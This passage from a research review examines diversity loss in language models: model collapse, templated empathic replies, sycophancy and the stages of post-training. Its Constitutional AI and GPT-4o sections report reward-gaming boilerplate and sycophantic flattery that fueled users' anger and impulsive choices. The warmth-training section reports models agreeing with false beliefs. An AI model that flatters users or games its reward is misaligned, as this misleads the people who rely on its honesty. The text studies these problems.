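*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured this loss with a simple model that predicts each word mainly from the two before it. The first version learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version learned from text the previous one wrote. After 12 generations, 20% of the rare words remained in the training text. A calculation based only on chance losses predicted the same figure.

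Le also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, resetting it to its original weights before training each generation. After ten generations without fresh human text, the training data kept 59% of its rare words. It kept 69% when 10% of the data was fresh, 81% when 30% was fresh and 89% when half was fresh. Without fresh text, the data lost far fewer rare words than expected from chance alone, probably because the original weights kept reintroducing lost words.

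Many programs that sample text from a model leave out its least likely words, which can turn chance losses into a steady bias toward common expressions. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), a model repeatedly retrained on its own scientific abstracts began to fill them with links to code and data. Real abstracts in its field often contain one such link. In story writing, the share of three-word sequences that were distinct was 70.6% in human text, 44.2% in the first model, which had learned only from human stories, and 38.6% after six rounds. Retraining on its own stories therefore caused less than a fifth of the total drop.

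Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, found that some stylistic markers can become more common without any grader. Liu trained GPT-2 on its own text over 11 generations, counting the original model as the first. Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126%, hedges such as "perhaps" by 44% and em-dashes by 29%. Question marks fell by 92% and exclamation marks by 99%. A control that received fresh human text each generation showed no such pattern.

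The text also scored higher on a standard measure of word variety, so that measure would not have revealed the growing habits. Liu attributes the pattern partly to grammar, because questions and passives require more nested structure than a word like "however". The results also depended on the sampling settings. In a shorter test that sampled directly from the model's probabilities, surface markers fell by about 11% on average.

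A software setting can also exaggerate how quickly a model loses variety when it is retrained on its own writing. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained a small model three times on its own continuations, and the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15%. Every reply in every generation used the same random seed, which determines the seemingly random choices a program makes while writing. As a result, the model kept choosing the same words, and training made those words even more likely. When each reply had its own seed, the share stayed above 99%. Most of the eight models tested with separate seeds drifted slowly, but three became incoherent while still scoring well on variety.

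### How much human text is enough?

Recycling becomes much more powerful when developers keep only the replies that a grader prefers. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyze a loop in which a model writes many candidates, a grader picks one with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the next model learns from the winners. With one grader and a large pool of candidates, each round gives

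new probability of a reply ∝ old probability · exp(score)

The laughing emoji's advantage of 0.41 multiplies its odds by about 1.5 per round. If it starts in 1% of replies, it reaches 37% after ten rounds and 97% after 20. Twenty rounds have the same effect as training once to the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Each round starts from the previous model, so no fixed reference limits the total change.

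Fresh human text can provide one. Suppose humans use the emoji in 1% of replies, and each new model reproduces its training data exactly. If a fixed share of that data is fresh, the emoji eventually settles at these levels:

| Share of fresh human text | Replies with the emoji |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 1.9% |

When human text makes up less than about one-third of the mix, selection raises the emoji's frequency in each round more than the human text lowers it, at least while the emoji is rare. A stronger preference for the emoji would require more human text to offset it.

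Studies may disagree about whether fresh data prevents collapse partly because they measure different things. A study that measures a marker favored by selection will find that more human text is needed than one that measures chance losses. In Le's experiments without a grader, even 10% fresh text stopped the decline, although only after many rare words had disappeared. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) concludes that fresh data only slows the loss and predicts that variety will eventually reach zero, though some of its runs hadn't collapsed after 50 generations. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small fixed share isn't enough and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied.

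Another common remedy is to keep all earlier data and add each new batch to it. This prevented any loss of rare words in Le's simple model, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research suggesting that it only delays collapse. That seems to be true when the selector is biased. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to prove that selecting outputs close to one ideal eventually eliminates variety, even when training keeps all the data. The original human text remains, but its share shrinks. If every batch is the same size, it makes up half the data after one round and less than 5% after 20. By contrast, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that mixing original data into every round can keep a model near its starting distribution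 while its reward still improves.

Using graders with different tastes can also help preserve variety, even without new human text. Falahati and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. When one grader always favored the same kind, the effective number of kinds fell to 1.03. Two graders with different favorites, used equally often, kept it at 3.0, and five kept it at 5.4. But when one of two graders made only 30% of the selections, the number fell to 1.04, so the kind favored by a less-used grader can still disappear. Several humor graders wouldn't protect variety either if they all liked the same emoji.

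## Warmth and the standard empathic reply

A model can repeat itself without reusing a single phrase. Chatbots often answer people in distress with the same moves in the same order: they express sympathy, restate the problem, call the feeling understandable and then offer advice. These two invented replies share almost no wording but follow the same sequence:

| Move | To someone who missed a promotion | To someone whose friend has stopped calling |
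|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | I'm so sorry. | Oh, I hate that this happened. |
| Paraphrasing | You covered for your manager all year, and they picked someone else. | After ten years of weekly calls, she's gone quiet. |
| Validation | Anyone would be angry. | It makes sense to feel hurt. |
| Advice | You could ask what decided it. | Maybe send her a short note. |
| Information | Many companies give feedback on request. | People often withdraw when they're struggling. |

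Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, measured how common this sequence is. They sorted the language of supportive replies into ten tactics. Five are in the table. The others are empowerment ("You've got this"), reappraisal (offering a new way to see the situation), self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience of one's own), assistance (offering personal help) and questioning.

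They ran two studies, with a total of 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human replies. In the first, 27 people with psychology degrees or similar training and three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) answered 101 Reddit posts. Human coders labeled the moves in the replies phrase by phrase. The second study used 1,000 posts and newer models from the same three families. Its human replies were the most upvoted comments of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the moves.

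The researchers then wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per move, and looked for patterns that fit many strings. The opening pattern they found is

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

X stands for emotional expression, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for empowerment, A for advice and I for information. A question mark makes a step optional, and a plus sign means one or more moves from the set in brackets. The full template then alternates between comforting and practical moves. A shorter reply also matches if it ends at an earlier stage.

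| Writers | Opening pattern | Full template |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first study | 88–92% | 83–90% |
| People with psychology training | 61% | 40% |
| Models, second study | 62–88% | 60–83% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% |

When the full template matched a model's reply, it covered 81–92% of the reply's moves. The researchers had fitted the template to the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test. Models' replies matched the template less often there, but still far more often than people's replies did.

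A single reply from a model looks as varied as a human one. In the first study, both averaged a little more than five different moves. The sameness appears only when replies are compared, because the models nearly always used the moves that people used most. For example, people paraphrased in 91% of their replies, and the models in 97–100%.

The models rarely or never used some moves. In the first study, they asked a question in only 1–11% of replies and never disclosed a personal experience, whereas people did so in 17% of replies. There is good reason for a model not to invent personal experiences, and questions had little use because each exchange ended after one reply. A related study of real conversations found that models asked questions in 25–34% of their turns, compared with 42% for people.

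The template doesn't include questions, personal stories or offers of help, which also affects the match rates. A reply that begins "That happened to me too" fails to match it from the first sentence. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure, which probably explains much of the gap in match rates between those comments and the models' replies.

### Did reward produce the template?

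The study can't settle this because all six models had finished their training, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison that includes base models. If a base model already followed the template when it continued a support forum's text, reward could at most have strengthened the habit. Researchers could find out by giving the same posts to a base model and to the same model after SFT and after preference training.

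The instructions could also have contributed. Gueorguieva and colleagues told each model that it was a peer supporter and asked for 100 to 150 words, but told the human writers in the first study to reply as a close friend, at any length. People might expect a peer supporter to acknowledge feelings first, while a friend can start with a story. The length limit is less likely to explain the template. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it, averaging 234 words, the same as the human writers, yet 88% of its replies matched the opening pattern.

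The comparison is also between one model and many people. Each of the 27 human writers in the first study may have had their own favorite order, and the group would still have looked varied. Comparing different replies by the same person would show how much of the human variety comes from differences between people. But this mismatch wouldn't explain why three companies' models all converged on the same order.

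In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for empathy. They measured "stickiness", the probability that a move in one turn appears again in the next. Stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for three older chat models. They then trained two small Qwen3 models with GRPO, using a reward model built from more than 36,000 preferences between counseling replies. Stickiness rose from 0.51 to 0.65 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the other.

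But the replies also grew from about 70 words to about 200, and a reply with more moves will repeat more of them by chance. The models made roughly 4.5 of the ten moves per reply before training and 6.5 after. If they picked moves at random each turn, any given move would reappear 45% of the time before training and 65% after, so the extra moves could account for the whole increase in stickiness. Part of the gap between people and models may also come from length, since the human turns averaged only 21 words. Stickiness also ignores the order of the moves, so this experiment can't show whether reward made the sequence more rigid.

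Developers can also write the order, validation before advice, into the grading. *DecoupledESC* (2025), a method for training models to give emotional support, uses a prompt to decide which preference pairs are good enough for training. The prompt counts it as an error to give advice before acknowledging the user's feelings, so the pairs that pass tend to favor replies that validate first. It also counts copy-paste language as an error, but a judge that reads one pair at a time can't detect that hundreds of specific, well-worded replies all follow the same order.

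### Is a template that works a failure?

Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 500 people to rate replies from the first study for empathy on a five-point scale, without telling them who had written each one. The three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. Acknowledging a problem before offering solutions may be part of warmth itself, rather than only a marker of it. The template would then be like the coffee joke, a decent answer that a model gives too often.

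These ratings don't show that readers liked the template itself, because the models' replies may have differed from the human ones in other ways, such as polish. A more direct test would compare the ratings of the 40% of human replies that matched the template with those of the other human replies.

Each person also rated only four to eight replies from a mix of writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern only after several interactions. Preference training usually has the same limitation, because graders score each reply separately.

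Evidence about repeated exposure is mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 1,996 people for a month. At first, participants rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable on a 100-point scale in emotional conversations than in political ones. That advantage shrank by 0.20 points per session, so it would disappear after about 20 sessions. Relationship-seeking AI also lost appeal over time, and too much warmth put people off.

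Two other studies found no such fatigue. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants kept rating a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users, as more understanding. But they also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral AI, so high ratings don't prove the replies were good for them. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes perceived 35% more empathy from it at the end than at the start.

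These studies varied the AI's manner or the kind of conversation, but not how often the AI repeated its moves. Zhan and colleagues studied repetition in 69 conversations and found that users whose chatbot repeated more moves were somewhat less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). This evidence is weak because three other measures of satisfaction showed no significant relationship, and this one would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four measures.

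A better experiment would give two groups equally well-rated replies for several weeks, with one group always getting the standard order and the other getting varied orders. For now, there is little reason to think the template harms someone who asks for support once. Regular users might tire of it or find it reassuring.

### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

An early paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), links a comforting phrase more closely to reward. Researchers at Anthropic had a language model compare replies using written principles, trained a reward model on its choices, and then used reinforcement learning. When they trained too long, the model being trained could add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most red-teaming prompts, which are messages written to provoke harmful replies. Other answers became too harsh.

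The researchers called this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Reassurance may well have improved some answers, but the policy learned to add it to answers where it did little good. The phrase appeared with overtraining against a grader, so reward is a much more likely cause here than in the template study. The paper illustrates the problem with sample replies, so it doesn't show how quickly the phrase spread.

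One remedy was to rewrite the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. Another was to train the reward model on soft labels, the probabilities the feedback model gave each reply, instead of only on which reply it preferred. Soft labels gave much better results overall.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, soft labels could help with stock phrases in particular. Suppose the feedback model gives the reassuring reply a 60% chance of being better in every comparison. With hard labels, that reply is labeled better every time, so the reward model can keep widening the gap between the scores. The best-fitting gap for soft labels of 0.6 is only about 0.41, the same as for the laughing emoji, though a policy can still exploit a gap of that size.

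When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Soft labels taken from them would have been almost the same as hard labels, so the researchers limited how extreme the probabilities could be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update came from OpenAI, which had far more data on what users liked. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

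Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the shift larger. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the new reward, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

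OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

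In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply at that moment. Someone angry at a colleague may like a reply that tells them to send the furious email, then regret sending it the next day.

Sycophancy resembles validation, one of the moves in the empathic template. A reply can validate a feeling ("It makes sense that you're angry") or a decision ("You're right to send it"), and a grader that gives credit for supportive language could easily reward both. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are already overrepresented among the model's high-scoring replies. Soubki and colleagues' hitchhiking labels spread under a similar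 condition.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Training a model to be warm might make it agree with users more, even without a grader. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with SFT alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations donated by users and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

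The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors, especially when the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong belief to the question:

| Version of the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
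| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them gently, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

To check whether any retraining would have raised the error rate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and condition. The researchers suggest that warm language in human writing often accompanies a reluctance to contradict. A model that learns the language could also learn the reluctance.

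Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the first study lacked. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions of them. On the three tests that both studies used, covering trivia, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. So training on these conversations reduced accuracy even without added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the difference between long chats and short factual questions.

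The two controls seem to conflict, but they used different models and data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models, which may lose less from retraining. GPT-4o had also rewritten their cold replies, whereas the plain replies in the later study were ChatGPT's originals, which may be worse examples to learn from. Training small and large models on neutral rewrites by GPT-4o would help separate these explanations.

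The new control is less informative about sycophancy. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's view in only about 4–6% of cases on Shi and colleagues' test, so training for warmth could not have lowered that rate much.

Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does have a cost. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. Warm training now barely affected trivia or misconceptions. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, honesty changed as follows:

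| Model | Warm tone throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23 points | −8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13 points | −6 points |

Uniform warmth gave worse results than the suited tone in all three models. This dataset had no neutral version, and the suited tone included deliberately firm replies to questions that invited agreement, so firmness may explain part of the difference.

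Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward for empathy. Its empathy improved, but it became worse at recalling facts and at staying honest under pressure, and slightly more sycophantic. This is the closest test of rewarding warmth itself, but it was a single run with no neutral-reward run for comparison, so their objection to the earlier study applies here too.

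Current models still have trouble separating comfort from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Prompting them to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to validate feelings when they should have. About half of these new failures were severe.

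## How much variety preference training removes

Standard empathic replies are alike in ways that a count of repeated phrases would miss. Estimates of how much training reduces variety therefore depend on what researchers count, and variety can rise on one reasonable measure while falling on another.

### How researchers measure variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled sets of replies and compared them in three ways:

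- Distinct word sequences: the number of different sequences of one to five words, adjusted for the length of the text.
- Distance in meaning: an encoder turns each reply into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. It is near 0 if all the replies mean much the same thing.
- Logical variety: another model checks whether sentences from different replies contradict or imply each other. More contradictions give a higher score.

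Researchers who can sort replies into kinds, such as different jokes, can also use entropy to calculate the effective number of kinds. Average entropy per token can rank models differently. Suppose one model picks among five jokes with equal odds at the first word and then recites the rest. Over 20 tokens, its entropy averages 0.08 nats per token. Another model always tells the same joke but chooses between two equally likely synonyms in five places. Its entropy averages 0.17 nats per token over the same length, about twice as much. This is why O'Mahony and colleagues measured token predictions and finished replies separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

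A marker can also multiply while a measure of variety holds steady. Suppose a model writes three one-line jokes: "My toaster finally popped the question", "Bees commute through heavy pollen" and "Ghosts love unfinished basements". It then starts ending each one with the same laughing emoji:

| Measure | Without the emoji | With the emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 12 of 12 | 15 of 15 |
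| Effective number of jokes | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct single words | 15 of 15 | 16 of 18 |
| Jokes with the emoji | 0% | 100% |

Here the emoji counts as a word. It follows a different word each time, so every two-word sequence is still unique. Only the number of unique single words falls, and in 200-word replies it would barely fall.

The choice of replies matters too. Researchers can compare replies to one prompt, replies to different prompts, or replies from different companies' models.

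### Which stage removes variety

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF based on about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were substantially less varied than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but this difference was smaller and appeared only on some measures. But the RLHF model performed better on inputs unlike its training data.

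But the same study found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The SFT model in that comparison had learned from replies by a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so it may have had little variety left to lose. Kirk and colleagues measured variety only from SFT onward, so their results don't show how much was lost during SFT itself.

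Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss from the beginning. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model as it stood after each stage, and tested 13 versions on 15 tasks with 16 replies per prompt. The preference stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table gives the change in distance in meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score:

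| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT, when they imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and went through a second round of SFT on examples from a wider range of sources. This raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so SFT can also restore variety if its examples are varied enough.

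DPO then removed 37% of the variety the Instruct model had left, but only about a tenth of what the Think model had left. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the effect of preference training depends heavily on what SFT has already removed, so no single percentage can describe it.

The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. They were also much less capable, solving 50–61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Distance in meaning, the measure of variety used here, includes differences between wrong answers, and the RL-Zero models still gave many of those. Their variety therefore need not conflict with the finding by d'Aliberti and colleagues that checkable rewards made correct solutions less varied.

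For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from giving fewer wrong answers and how much came from less variety among correct ones. Less variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss in a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% in one test of Python programming.

In story writing, the Think line's wording became more varied (its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories became more alike in meaning (the distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20). The effective number of different stories out of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing.

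*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety differently, by how hard each reply is for a model to predict from the earlier ones. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same family, variety fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning. Word-based and meaning-based scores agreed with this measure on replies matched for length, so the split that Karouzos and colleagues found in stories doesn't occur everywhere.

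Games are a more practical measure because a predictable player loses. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a program that knew the model's probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a player who hid at random would score 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. Tülu 3, trained from the same base model, scored 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO and −34 after the full recipe. SFT and DPO each made the model much easier to find, although presumably neither stage had anything to do with hiding.

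### Similarity between different models

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have all told the same coffee joke. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight models on average.

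These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two replies that express different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference value of 0.1–0.2, but it came from replies to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a fairer value from the original replies. Two replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.71 between two companies' models may therefore show only that their replies answer the same prompt.

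Some excess similarity remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models would have been one if the models were completely separate and about 22 if their replies were thoroughly mixed.

Counting ideas avoids having to interpret similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time 50 times, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. People might choose that comparison very often too, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

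Neither study compared the models before and after preference training, so neither shows how much of the similarity comes from that training.

### Describing a choice without making it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. In 200 separate calls, it gave the same answer 94.3% of the time. With uneven targets, such as 70% A and 30% B, it gave one answer in at least 98% of calls. When they swapped the two percentages, the model switched from A to B but still didn't mix them.

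The same model could describe these distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability in the wrong place. Its descriptions had an average error of 0.03, while its choices, when it was asked for one at a time, had errors of 0.43 to 0.52 across eight ways of asking, including step-by-step reasoning.

The first test was fairly easy, because the prompt stated the percentages and the model mostly had to repeat them. Survey questions were a harder test, because the model had to estimate how Americans had answered without being given the percentages. When the model described the public's answers directly, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one at a time.

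This failure can occur without preference training. In a test of three smaller models, each instruction-tuned version had a larger average error than its base model, including a version of Mistral 7B whose developers describe only SFT. The base models weren't reliable either. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO increased it by similar amounts.

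### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who trace mode collapse to typicality bias, developed verbalized sampling, which uses a model's ability to describe a range of replies. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The model then lists jokes such as "What do you call sad coffee? Depresso", with a probability of 0.10. The user can also ask only for jokes below a chosen probability, which favors more unusual ones.

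Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each kind of prompt has its own most likely answer, which is a single popular joke when the prompt requests one joke and a list of different jokes when it requests a distribution. They report that requesting a distribution produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as direct requests, and 25.7% higher scores from human raters. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more.

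This is good evidence that training suppresses many replies without erasing them, because a prompt can't bring back a joke that the model can no longer write. Jang and colleagues found similar evidence. In some of their tests, the second option was more than a million times less likely than the first, so even the maximum permitted sampling temperature couldn't bring it back, but changing the request could. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls for a random number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

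It is much less certain that verbalized sampling recovers the base model's own distribution. West and Potts asked models for lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10. The base models most often repeated three numbers, as a random process would. The post-trained models most often repeated none, which happens by chance only about once in 650 lists. A request for five jokes may therefore produce five different ones only because the model avoids repeats in lists. The probabilities it states needn't match how often it would tell each joke. Comparing the method with a plain request for five jokes would show how much asking for probabilities adds.

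More measured diversity also doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised diversity on most measures based on meaning vectors. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. That count may be too low, because up to 45% of the replies to the reworded prompts couldn't be classified. It would be useful to count ideas under verbalized sampling too.

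Verbalized sampling left a third of the base model's diversity unrecovered. That third may be gone, or a different prompt may recover it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only turning off the model's written reasoning, and the failure of that change is weak evidence that other prompts would fail too.

### When models are too varied

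More variety isn't always better. A model that simulates survey respondents should vary as much as people do, and it can miss in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision ratio:

R = (chance that two of the model's replies match) / (chance that two people's replies match)

If R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and if it is below 1, the model is too varied. For longer replies, R is based on the average similarity of two replies instead of the chance that they match.

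The researchers tested four small Gemma and Qwen chat models. On three large social surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers were much too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. SFT on human answers raised ratios that were below 1 and lowered those above 1. On the surveys, it brought all four models close to 1.

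The paper also proves a limit on the error:

|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

C is the chance that two replies match. If the KL divergence between the model's distribution and people's is 0.01, their values of C can differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely matches people's distribution must therefore closely match their variety. This fits the Olmo results, in which two teachers reduced the model's variety and broader examples restored some of it. But matching people's distribution requires many human answers to similar prompts, which developers are more likely to have for a survey than for a joke.

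### The "not X but Y" habit

A single marker can be too common in one kind of writing and too rare in another. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted sentences like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself, often to say something stronger. Boggia compared human texts with texts by three sizes of Claude, and the figures below are uses per 10,000 words:

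| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Only the differences in oratory and informal answers were significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches came from speakers such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so changes in public speaking since then could explain some of the gap in oratory.

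The detector also weakens the comparison. In a test on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model writing were correct, but only 17% of its hits in human writing were. If the English version makes similar errors, the true gap in oratory is far larger than the table shows, while the gap in informal answers nearly disappears. The evidence for overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence for underuse.

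*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) also found that "rather than" and "X, not Y" had become much more common in research papers since 2019, and that "rather than" was even more common in papers that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol wrote. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same habit in Mandarin, distinguishes how often a model uses the construction from whether it suits the context. The construction is useful when a reader might believe the claim it denies, so models should still use it sometimes.

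Boggia tried several ways to reduce the habit in Italian, where people use the construction about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words in argument and oratory:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction (oratory) | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain versions | 75.4 | 1.7 |

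The starting rates differ because the tests used different prompts and models. After DPO, the model ranked the training pairs correctly but still used the construction. SFT almost eliminated it, probably because it trained the model to write the plain version.

The one-line instruction seems to have brought the average rate in oratory close to the human rate, but the two larger Claude models stopped using the construction entirely, so the smallest must have produced nearly all the remaining cases. Boggia also varied the strength of the SFT adjustment. At three-quarters strength, the model matched the human rate in arguments but never used the construction in speeches. These tests counted the construction and didn't measure whether the texts kept their meaning or quality.

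### Vague rewards or post-training in general?

These findings concern post-training in general, and much of this loss can happen without a vague reward. SFT alone can remove most of a model's variety, as it did in the Think models. The favorite numbers and predictable hiding places also have little to do with anyone's taste in humor or warmth.

The "not X but Y" habit could come from vague preferences, since raters may like emphatic sentences. Boggia thinks preference training is probably the main cause but didn't test a base model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found heavy use mainly in commercial models and says this fits with the habit coming from their preference data. This is weak evidence, because commercial models differ from open ones in many other ways.

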